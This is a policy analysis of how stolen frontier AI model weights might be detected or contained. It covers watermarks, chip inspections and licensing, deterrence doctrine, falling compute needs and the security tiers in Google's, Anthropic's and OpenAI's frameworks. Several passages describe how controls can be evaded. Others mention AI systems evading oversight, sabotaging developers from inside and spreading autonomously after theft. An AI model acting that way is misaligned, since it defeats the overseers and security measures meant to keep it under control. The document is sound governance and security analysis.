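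Someone needs the weights to read this kind of mark. It could help identify a file that a criminal offered for sale or that police found on a seized server, but it wouldn't help anyone watching a data centre from outside. A developer could try a different kind of fingerprint by training the model to give a distinctive reply to a secret question, then putting that question to any suspicious service that answers messages from strangers. This wouldn't detect agents doing research in a private data centre, because they would never receive the question.

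Resemblance between two models is weak evidence of theft, because a model distilled from another's answers may write like the original even though nobody stole any weights. An identifying code, made of small changes to the weights, could help to distinguish theft from distillation, since a company that copies only a model's answers doesn't copy those changes. But if a thief distilled a stolen model into a new one, the new model would lack the code too.

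### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can open the racks, count the chips and compare serial numbers with a register. This already happens on a modest scale, with BIS checking some American goods abroad and Nvidia sending people to confirm that its products are still at customers' sites. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out several methods that governments could introduce in about a year.

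Such checks look for missing chips. To find a stolen model, inspectors would also have to examine files and running programs, and the developer would have to give them its watermark key or something else to compare with the weights. Few companies or governments would welcome such inspections, because the same machines might hold their own models, customers' data or military work.

Inspectors would also have to freeze the machines almost as soon as they arrived, or leave monitoring equipment in place all year. An unannounced visit could catch someone hiding chips, because moving hundreds of servers takes days. But an owner could send a large model's weights elsewhere over a fast connection in under half an hour, or delete them if there was already a copy elsewhere.

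Nuclear inspectors can use a cloth to pick up tiny particles of enriched uranium long after the material itself has gone, but an accelerator's memory keeps no trace of a model once it has lost power. Data-centre inspectors would have to depend on logs and disks, which the owner may have altered.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Registers, pings and inspections can at best alert somebody to a problem, but chips that need regular licence renewals could cut the thief off. Such a chip would work for a fixed time or number of operations, then slow down or stop unless it received a new licence with a digital signature that only the regulator or manufacturer could produce. With a 30-day licence, a smuggled chip would stop within a month of the regulator noticing it was missing.

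The regulator would still have to know which chips to refuse a licence. A front company with convincing paperwork would keep receiving licences while it ran a stolen model. Licensing would therefore work best against chips that had gone missing, or after a developer or intelligence agency had traced the model to particular machines.

Licensed chips of this kind are only a proposal. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster originally wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. The draft that CSIS describes avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process. Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to try again in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

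The caution is understandable, because anyone who stole the signing key could keep banned chips running, and an attacker who took the licensing service offline could stop chips that hospitals and banks relied on. Foreign customers might also prefer a supplier that couldn't switch off their computers, which would help Huawei. A new licensing requirement would do little about the 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in China, whose owners could refuse any update that added a licence check.

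### Who would let the inspectors in?

All the methods except satellite photography depend on authority over the machines or the companies that sell them. The United States can order an inspection in Virginia and put conditions on chips that Nvidia sells to Malaysia, but it can't send inspectors into a Chinese government data centre. If China had stolen a model, admitting inspectors to look for it would risk exposing its espionage.

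China objects even to conditions on American chips. When Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It seems very unlikely to accept American inspectors without getting something substantial in return.

China could gain access to American sites through a treaty under which both countries declared their large data centres, let in each other's inspectors and limited automated AI research, whichever model was doing it. Neither would have to admit to a theft. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a technical version, in which chips would run certain large jobs only if several parties approved, much as some nuclear weapons need a code to be armed. China would have to build the same controls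 into Huawei's chips and let others check them.

A treaty that limited large research programmes would not cover an espionage unit with 100 accelerators. A country can also suddenly stop consenting to oversight. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later. A country that left an AI treaty would keep its chips and any weights it had stolen.

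Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely more on threats than on permission. They argue that if a state bid aggressively for dominance in AI, its rivals would secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. A state might accept that transparency to reassure rivals who would otherwise assume the worst.

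The threat of attack would be most credible against a huge, visible project. If China gathered a third of its chips for a research programme built on a stolen model, the United States might detect it and know what to attack. Thousands of separate copies in dozens of ordinary data centres would be much harder to stop. Sabotage can ruin a training run that took months, but someone with a backup of the weights can restart inference elsewhere the same day.

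It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, AI research advances in small steps that outsiders can't easily see, so a government might attack on bad intelligence or wait too long. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe setting thresholds for an attack, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date as "wicked problems" with no purely technical solution. The doctrine might also encourage theft. A country that feared an American monopoly could catch up by stealing the leading model, which would be far less dangerous than bombing the data centre that ran it.

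Governments have more reason to cooperate against terrorists and criminals, since none of them wants such groups to have these models. For that purpose, Hendrycks and colleagues propose monitoring chip shipments, keeping inventories and using geolocation. Each government could do this on its own territory without opening its research to rivals. A government would still struggle to notice a gang renting 16 accelerators, but if a victim traced an attack to those machines, a provider in a cooperating country could switch them off within hours.

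## How long does a shortage of computing protect?

Export controls, customer checks and data-centre oversight all work better when a harmful use needs many chips. If better methods reduce that number every year, a thief who is short of chips today may have enough later without buying any more.

### Falling costs and growing demand

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, treats this as an economic problem. Each actor, whether a state, company or gang, compares what an AI capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost tends to fall as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, even if none of them has become more hostile.

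Governments will tolerate only some of these actors having the capability. As demand grows, they have to hold back more of the others, and enforcement becomes more burdensome. The controls can eventually become unsustainable even if nobody relaxes them. Sytsma concludes that controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A government that could reliably prevent either of those two would therefore keep its controls working.

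Suppose a capability costs $300 million to acquire, and the cost falls sixfold a year, to $50 million after one year, about $8 million after two and $1.4 million after three. If the capability were worth $1 billion to a large state, $80 million to a technology company and $2 million to a criminal group, only the state would pay for it today. The company would pay within a year and the group within three. Export controls that doubled the price would delay the company and the group by less than five months each, and wouldn't deter the state. Sytsma therefore expects such controls to affect mainly actors who are close to deciding, and to delay the spread of a capability without containing it permanently.

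Stealing a model has the same effect as a sudden fall in the cost of developing it. RAND's upper bound for a standard state operation is $10 million. If development costs fell sixfold each year, a cost of $300 million would take about two years to fall to $10 million.

### How fast does the need for chips fall?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the sixfold rate. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and related each model's position to the computing used to train it:

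C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is capability, F is the number of operations in the training run, k is the benefit of extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, ln(F) can fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year without any loss of capability, which divides the computing needed by about six.

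The table applies this rate and three others to a training run that needs 10,000 accelerators today. The last column shows when 300 would be enough, which is roughly the number a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without needing a licence under the November rule.

| Annual fall in computing needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 300 are enough |
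|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 5.1 years |
| Threefold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 | 3.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1,700 | 280 | 46 | 2.0 years |
| Twentyfold | 500 | 25 | 1 | 1.2 years |

All four rates are within the range of published estimates. Bengio and colleagues cite two- to sixfold a year, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites three- to sixtyfold. Ho and colleagues' range is from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The first two Llama families imply a rate of four or five, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. Extra computing helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but have no strong reason to discard it.

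If a thief has 1/s of the chips it needs, and the number needed falls g-fold a year, the shortage lasts ln(s)/ln(g) years. A tenfold shortage would last 15 months if the need fell sixfold a year and 25 months if it fell threefold. A hundredfold shortage would last only twice as long as a tenfold one, so even very strict controls gain less time than one might expect. The thief's stock of chips may also be growing. If it grew as fast as the stock inside China in 2026, from about 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a tenfold shortage would last about a year instead of 15 months.

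Automated research could shorten these periods further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that improving algorithms is intellectual work, which AI may take over relatively early. If AI doubled the pace of that work, the need for computing would fall sixfold every six months and every period in the table would halve. But a thief would benefit only from methods it had learned, stolen or rediscovered.

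### Running a stolen model doesn't get six times cheaper

Ho and colleagues measured only the computing used in final training runs, not inference, and left out models distilled from other models. A better training method discovered a year after a theft won't make the stolen file smaller. If the model needs the memory of eight B300s today, it will probably need about as much next year, unless the thief finds a better way to compress it.

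The price of AI output can fall much faster than the cost of running a particular stolen model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year, though unevenly across tasks. But prices can fall because providers accept lower profits, or because a new, smaller model matches an old, large one, and neither change reduces the number of chips that the stolen model needs. Better serving software and better chips would help the thief, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing per dollar at only about 1.3 times a year. At that rate alone, the cost of running the same model would take almost nine years to fall tenfold.

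The sixfold figure matters more to a thief who wants to train a successor, or to run experiments on models of a fixed ability. A chip shortage is a serious obstacle to that work now, but may not be for long.

### How long until anyone can have a similar model?

A would-be thief could also wait for a comparable open-weight model. In early 2026, open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer for hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

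These figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. For a thief who wants reliable AI research, the longer estimate is probably the better guide.

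Capabilities take longer to reach ordinary computers. Epoch AI most recently found, in August 2025, that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model from LG, scored 74% on a test of PhD-level science questions that July, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The tests also mostly involved answering questions, so they are weak evidence of whether a gaming chip could run an agent capable of weeks of research. If the lag were similar for agents, controls on data-centre accelerators would stop constraining a small operation about a year after each advance.

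Stolen weights would therefore put a thief perhaps four to ten months ahead of someone who waited. A state might still value that lead highly if the stolen model could speed up the state's own research during those months.

### Do the leaders stay ahead?

Pilz, Heim and Brown counter that more efficient algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the leaders can move on while others catch up with what the leaders could do before.

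Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a company with ten times as much training compute as its rival and equally good algorithms would be ahead by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability. Better algorithms raise both companies' scores equally, so the gap stays the same. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, of which roughly 0.3 came from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. A rival whose computing stayed the same would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months through better algorithms alone. By then the leader would be about 0.7 units ahead, somewhat more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

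The leaders are still buying far more computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. More spending doesn't always mean larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably used less computing to train it.

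A lead is useful only if the stronger model can protect people from the weaker one. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet sent them to users. Better closed models existed, but they didn't protect anyone still waiting for the update. The counterargument also assumes that the leader can prevent its models from being stolen. A thief who could steal a new model every year would get much of the benefit of the leader's training budget.

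The evidence from China is hard to interpret. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that export controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare goes further, saying that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. It cites the growth of Chinese open-weight models from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models. But usage is an imperfect measure of the gap, because customers choose models partly on price. Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips. Some of their progress also came from distilling American models, which chip controls were never designed to prevent.

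### Is computing a good measure of danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, dispute the assumption that a model's danger rises with the computing used to train it. They think officials adopted this measure because chips are easy to count, and then lost sight of the harms they were trying to prevent. Ukraine's army, for instance, uses models with only millions of parameters on small processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Both uses require far less computing than the thresholds for large training runs.

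Their other objection is that the American government never defined which weapons uses it wanted to prevent, so it had no fixed standard of evidence for loosening the controls. The debate over the AI Diffusion Rule and H200 sales could therefore turn into a negotiation about industry and diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie would judge systems by their effects, using regularly updated tests of what a model can do with particular data, algorithms and hardware.

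This is a strong case against using training compute to decide which models are dangerous. It is a weaker case against restricting a thief's chips, because agents and automated research need chips to run, however much compute went into training the model. Gupta and Reddie's definition of a weapon would also fit automated research poorly. They count a system as a weapon if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm or if it is immediately capable of causing harm, perhaps after a trivial modification. A model that could spend six months building a dangerous successor might not qualify until the successor existed.

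### What to do with the time

Sytsma suggests extending the protection with enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Watching a few chip factories costs about the same however many people want chips, whereas inspecting every small data centre becomes more expensive with each new one. Barnett similarly recommends that governments keep chip production concentrated, limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large cloud companies, so that the chips stay in a few places that governments could track.

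Sytsma would use the time gained to protect the inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm, since those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, that could mean better screening of DNA orders and tighter control of pathogens. The advice is much harder to follow for AI research, because the main outside input is computing itself, and a shortage of computing protects less and less over time.

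Defences such as DNA screening would still help if a thief's research produced a model good at designing pathogens. They would do less against a state that used its research to gain a general military or economic lead, or against a successor model that its developers couldn't control.

Governments could also protect the ingredients of AI research other than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes securing algorithms and data, and stopping the spread of models that can automate restricted research, partly through better security at AI companies. To prevent such models from being built, an international agreement might require that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and that the model score below a set limit on tests of AI research. Companies that sell coding tools would strongly resist this.

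Barnett also prefers prevention, because he thinks training is much easier to restrict than use. Once a dangerous model exists, governments might have to monitor even small clusters of chips, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. But if companies are already close to automating AI research, there may be little time left to negotiate a ban on training such models.

Delay alone achieves little if nobody uses the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of decisions about releasing weights, gives the share of an adversary's harm that remains despite the delay as λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the yearly rate at which the adversary obtains a capability and ρ is the discount rate for future harm. If ρ is 5% and the adversary takes a year on average, 95% of the harm remains, and even an average delay of ten years leaves 67%. Above a certain λ, releasing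 the weights to everyone can be the better choice in the model, because withholding them also holds back defenders. But withholding can be better however quickly the adversary obtains the capability if misuse is severe or the penalty for irreversible release is heavy enough.

The calculation assumes that the harm is equally large no matter when the adversary obtains the capability. A year's delay would be worth much more if software companies used it to repair the flaws that a stolen model could exploit. Those repairs wouldn't hinder automated AI research in a rival's data centre, however.

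## Which capabilities do AI developers say need the strongest weight security?

If a shortage of chips would delay a thief by only a year or two, it matters a great deal how well developers guard the weights. The largest developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the protection each one requires. Holden Karnofsky, in essays for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called such capabilities "tripwires", because a developer whose model reached one would have to have certain protections in place before going further.

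Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a threshold at which a model's ability to do AI research calls for stronger security. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refer to RAND's security levels, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two grades of its own, High and Critical. The table draws on version 3.1 of Google's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's and version 2 of OpenAI's.

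| Developer | Capability | Weight security | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 2+ | Theft could do great damage, but those who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Google | Help with high-impact cyberattacks | Level 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation are possible |
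| Google | Large-scale manipulation | Level 2+ | Harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Google | Substantial acceleration of AI research | Level 3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, though the speed-up depends on more than the weights |
| Google | Full automation of AI research | Level 4 | A thief with enough compute could soon reach far stronger capabilities |
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | People with basic technical training could cause a catastrophe |
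| Anthropic | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | The model could replace scarce experts for a well-funded team |
| Anthropic | Automated research in key fields, including AI | Roughly SL4 | Every other threat could develop very quickly, and the balance of power could shift |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | The same "High" controls for all three | Existing dangers grow, or self-improvement may be starting to accelerate |
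| OpenAI | Critical capability in any of the three | Not yet specified; development halts until it is | A new kind of threat with no precedent |

Google added level 2+ to the scale. It consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing, such as background checks and a team that looks for insider threats. Google follows the goals behind RAND's levels rather than RAND's lists of measures, so a Google model at level 4 might lack some of the protections RAND suggested for SL4.

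### Google's reasons

Google asks who would gain most from a stolen model and whether society could defend itself afterwards. Its weapons threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, who would gain a lot from a model's help. But Google thinks they are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as the crime syndicates in RAND's OC3 class. Stronger security would mostly keep out attackers who need the model less.

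For hacking, Google judges that the cost of higher security is "likely not warranted" because defenders can adapt. This looks optimistic. The contests between attacking and defending agents gave mixed results, and less than five months after Google published version 3.1, OpenAI released a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. If such a model were stolen, defenders would have to fix those flaws before the thief could exploit them.

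Google applies the same two questions to AI research but reaches a different answer, recommending level 3 once AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. A thief could use a model that speeds up research to build more powerful models, which might also have the other dangerous capabilities. Society would have less time to adapt, and the consequences could be long-lasting.

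Google stops at level 3 because it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Someone who stole the weights would not get Google's engineers, internal code or chips. This is a good reason for a lower level while people still do much of the research, but it weakens as the model takes over their work.

For full automation, Google recommends level 4 and no longer makes this allowance. A model reaches this threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google says unrestricted access to such a model could let an actor with "adequate computational resources" quickly reach capabilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. It adds that the actor might itself be an AI system. Google thinks the result could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence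 against rapidly improving AI in the thief's hands.

Google doesn't say how much compute is adequate. By the estimates in earlier sections, a state with China's stock of chips could run hundreds of thousands of agents and still train a successor model, but a criminal gang could not. The thieves who could get the most use out of an automated researcher are therefore also the most likely to be able to steal it, which is the reverse of Google's argument about weapons.

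Outsiders would have trouble telling when Google should apply level 3. The acceleration threshold refers to what a model "has been used" to achieve, so strictly speaking a model crosses it only after research has sped up. Google tries to allow for this with earlier "alert thresholds", and it may use its own rate of progress to judge how close it is to the acceleration threshold. But its public statements about that rate in October and November 2026 were hard to reconcile.

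### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the software that staff install.

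A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Because such a team has more means to steal a model than a lone amateur, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4.

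Automated research gets the same rough level. The category covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model can cross the threshold in two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
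- AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend points to still greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity.

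METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is almost exactly at this threshold, but the range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026 it also specified that the threshold would not apply if AI assistance only made up for a slowdown from other causes, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic (2026) had reported in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached an earlier, lower threshold, which concerned entry-level research work.

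### Recommendations and promises

Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but its policy doesn't list SL4 among the measures the company expects to take regardless of what its competitors do. For novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as its present standard, ASL-3, applied to more uses of its models. In May 2025, it narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders working for a state. For automated research, it plans to run "moonshot" projects to find ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers, and to log and analyze all its critical development work.

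The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

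Anthropic still makes two conditional promises about models that cross the research threshold. If it clearly has a lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

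Google also says that level 4 must be "taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and that its recommended levels will have limited value to society if only some developers adopt them. A thief would steal from the least protected company with a similar model. Google may also continue with less than the recommended security if it finds its protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give to comparable models.

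This reasoning makes sense for each company alone, but it can leave all of them below the level they recommend, because each can cite the others' security as a reason not to adopt it first. SL4 would also slow research, according to both the frameworks and RAND's experts, so a company that adopted it early would face delays that its rivals avoided.

### How far do Google and Anthropic disagree?

Google asks for stronger security for automated research than for weapons, while Anthropic asks for the same security for automated research as for the worst weapons case. Much of this difference comes from where the companies draw their thresholds. Both ask for less security when a model helps people with modest means build a weapon than when it automates research. Google has no separate threshold for a model that replaces a world-class weapons scientist. If it did, it would probably ask for security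 above level 2+, because it considers who would gain most from a model, and in this case that would be well-funded teams.

Anthropic also asks for somewhat stronger security for research than for novel weapons, although it cites SL4 for both. For research, it explicitly includes attackers backed by top-tier states and wants controls that would stop malicious insiders, including the chief executive. For novel weapons, the required strength depends on which attackers are most plausible. The two companies' requirements are therefore closer than their security levels suggest.

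Google and Anthropic differ more clearly over partial automation. Google recommends level 3 when AI has substantially accelerated research, whereas Anthropic recommends SL4 once the pace of progress has doubled and seems likely to increase further, even if people still do part of the work. Google's caveat about whole systems explains the difference. Anthropic's current policy has no such caveat, but in May 2025 the company wrote that the dangers behind its lower research threshold generally did not depend on stolen weights, because they came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside.

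### OpenAI's two grades

OpenAI requires the same security controls for every capability it grades High, whether a model helps novices make known weapons, automates attacks on reasonably well-defended computers or speeds up AI research. These controls include encryption, strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI's framework gives no RAND level for them.

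OpenAI's research threshold is lower than Google's and Anthropic's. A model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI requires only security safeguards at this level, whereas for its other two categories it also requires protection against misuse by customers. Its reason is that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and the company will need to have invested heavily in security before a model reaches Critical.

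In OpenAI's framework, self-improvement reaches the Critical level when AI research is fully automated. The early sign would be an AI research scientist better than any human. The late sign would be producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks would then appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them. The framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards and security would be adequate. Such halts are a standard feature of these policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

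On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided it could not rule out the Critical level in hacking for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation of research machines and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run of that type. OpenAI resumed the run on 28 August, formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

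Little of what OpenAI published about this concerns theft. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Better isolation also makes it harder to take the weights out. But OpenAI gave no RAND level in these statements, so outsiders can't tell which attackers the measures are meant to stop.

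Hacking was the first capability to reach OpenAI's highest grade, yet Google recommends its lowest level of weight security for it. OpenAI may still change its approach to all three categories. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

### The European Code of Practice

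The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 explains how they can comply. Developers who sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. They must also take account of what their models can do now or will soon be able to do. The Code doesn't rank AI research capabilities against weapons capabilities or assign either a RAND level. It exempts models that are less capable than a model anyone can already download.

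OpenAI responds to the Code and a similar California law in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company lists one set of protections for unreleased weights, including approval by several people, detailed logs and limits on how fast anyone can query the model. It sorts capabilities into three tiers of danger but doesn't say that higher tiers get stronger protection against theft.

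### Autonomous action

None of the three developers has a separate level of weight security for a model that can act or spread on its own. Anthropic dropped autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards in 2024, explaining that the abilities it had originally considered didn't justify the next standard. OpenAI wants to study replication further before setting thresholds for it.

Where the frameworks address autonomy, they mostly cover risks from the developer's own copy of the model. Google tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight, but recommends no particular security level for this. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and responds with monitoring, code review and restricted access. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources despite active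 countermeasures, though the company calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

A thief who told a stolen agent to spread would escape all of that monitoring. Such an agent could also stay below every threshold for weight security, because it might need only moderate hacking skills if it supported itself through fraud. The developers could answer that a spreading agent would be dangerous mainly because it could hack, and that hacking has a separate threshold. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication fits that answer, since it counts only harm that doesn't rely on abilities the company already tracks.

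### Do any of them count on chip controls?

None of the three allows weaker weight security on the grounds that export controls or cloud checks might keep a thief short of chips. Google comes closest when it mentions adequate computational resources, but it treats them as a condition for the danger and doesn't lower the security level because of them. This is a little surprising, since Google does lower the level for hacking and manipulation because society can defend itself, and it could have treated restricted chips as another such defence.

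*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies whose AI agents do much of their research should be able to detect those agents seriously misusing company compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. The companies should also prevent the theft of critical software once rapid, autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. This proposal, too, leaves chip controls outside the company to others.

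Under Anthropic's policy, compute controls could reduce the security developers need, but only through an agreement. The policy calls for security calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, so organisations within such a regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If two countries could verify how each used its large data centres, their developers might need less protection against each other, but they would still have to keep out everyone who hadn't joined.

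Developers have good reason not to rely on chip controls in the meantime. They don't decide export policy, which has changed several times since 2022, and they have to choose their security before knowing which rules will apply when a theft occurs. A chip shortage also works best against small groups, many of which level 3 should already stop. Level 4 is needed mostly against states, at least one of which already has the chips.

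## Do AI research and autonomy make the strongest case for top-tier weight security?

Google recommends its highest level of weight security only for models that can fully automate AI research, and Anthropic puts such models roughly on a par with its worst weapons case. Their reasons, extended to autonomous agents, amount to this argument:

1. Theft removes the model's safeguards.
2. A thief who wants AI research or autonomous agents then needs little except compute.
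3. The attackers who could steal well-guarded weights mostly have compute already.
4. The harm can grow after the theft, and nobody can call the weights back.
5. Since little can stop the thief afterwards, developers have to prevent the theft.

If all of this is true, these models need protection against states, which means SL4 or SL5. But this doesn't show that they need it most, because parts of the argument apply equally to models that help with weapons or hacking.

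### Do the premises hold?

Any closed model loses its safeguards when it is stolen, but models that can automate AI research or act autonomously differ in what can still stop the thief. Someone who wants a stolen model's help with making a virus may still have to get an order past a DNA company's screening. A thief who owns enough chips can use a stolen model to run AI research experiments without going through any outside company.

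The claim that a thief needs little except compute fits a state or an AI company better than a gang, and it will fit future models better than present ones. AI companies still rely on people for much of their research, and a thief would need people with similar skills. Autonomous agents usually need an internet connection, accounts and, for hacking, targets with unpatched flaws.

China fits the claim about well-equipped thieves, since running 30,000 agents would take about 1.4% of the chips in the country. Russia and North Korea have capable hackers but too few chips for a large research programme, though either could run a few hundred agents. A dishonest employee might have access to the weights but no chips, and would probably look for a buyer.

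This part of the argument also weakens a common reason for treating AI research as special, which is that a thief needs no laboratory or pathogen to use a stolen model for it. A state that can steal well-guarded weights has laboratories too. Physical barriers mainly hold back weak groups, which are unlikely to get the weights.

A better reason is how much a state would gain from the theft. A government that wants a known biological weapon can already employ specialists, so a stolen model might only save it time. But if a government with many chips and weaker models stole a model that automates AI research, it could run the equivalent of a research staff that it couldn't hire at any price. The contrast is less clear for novel weapons, because a model that can do the work of one of the world's few hundred specialists might give even a state expertise it lacked.

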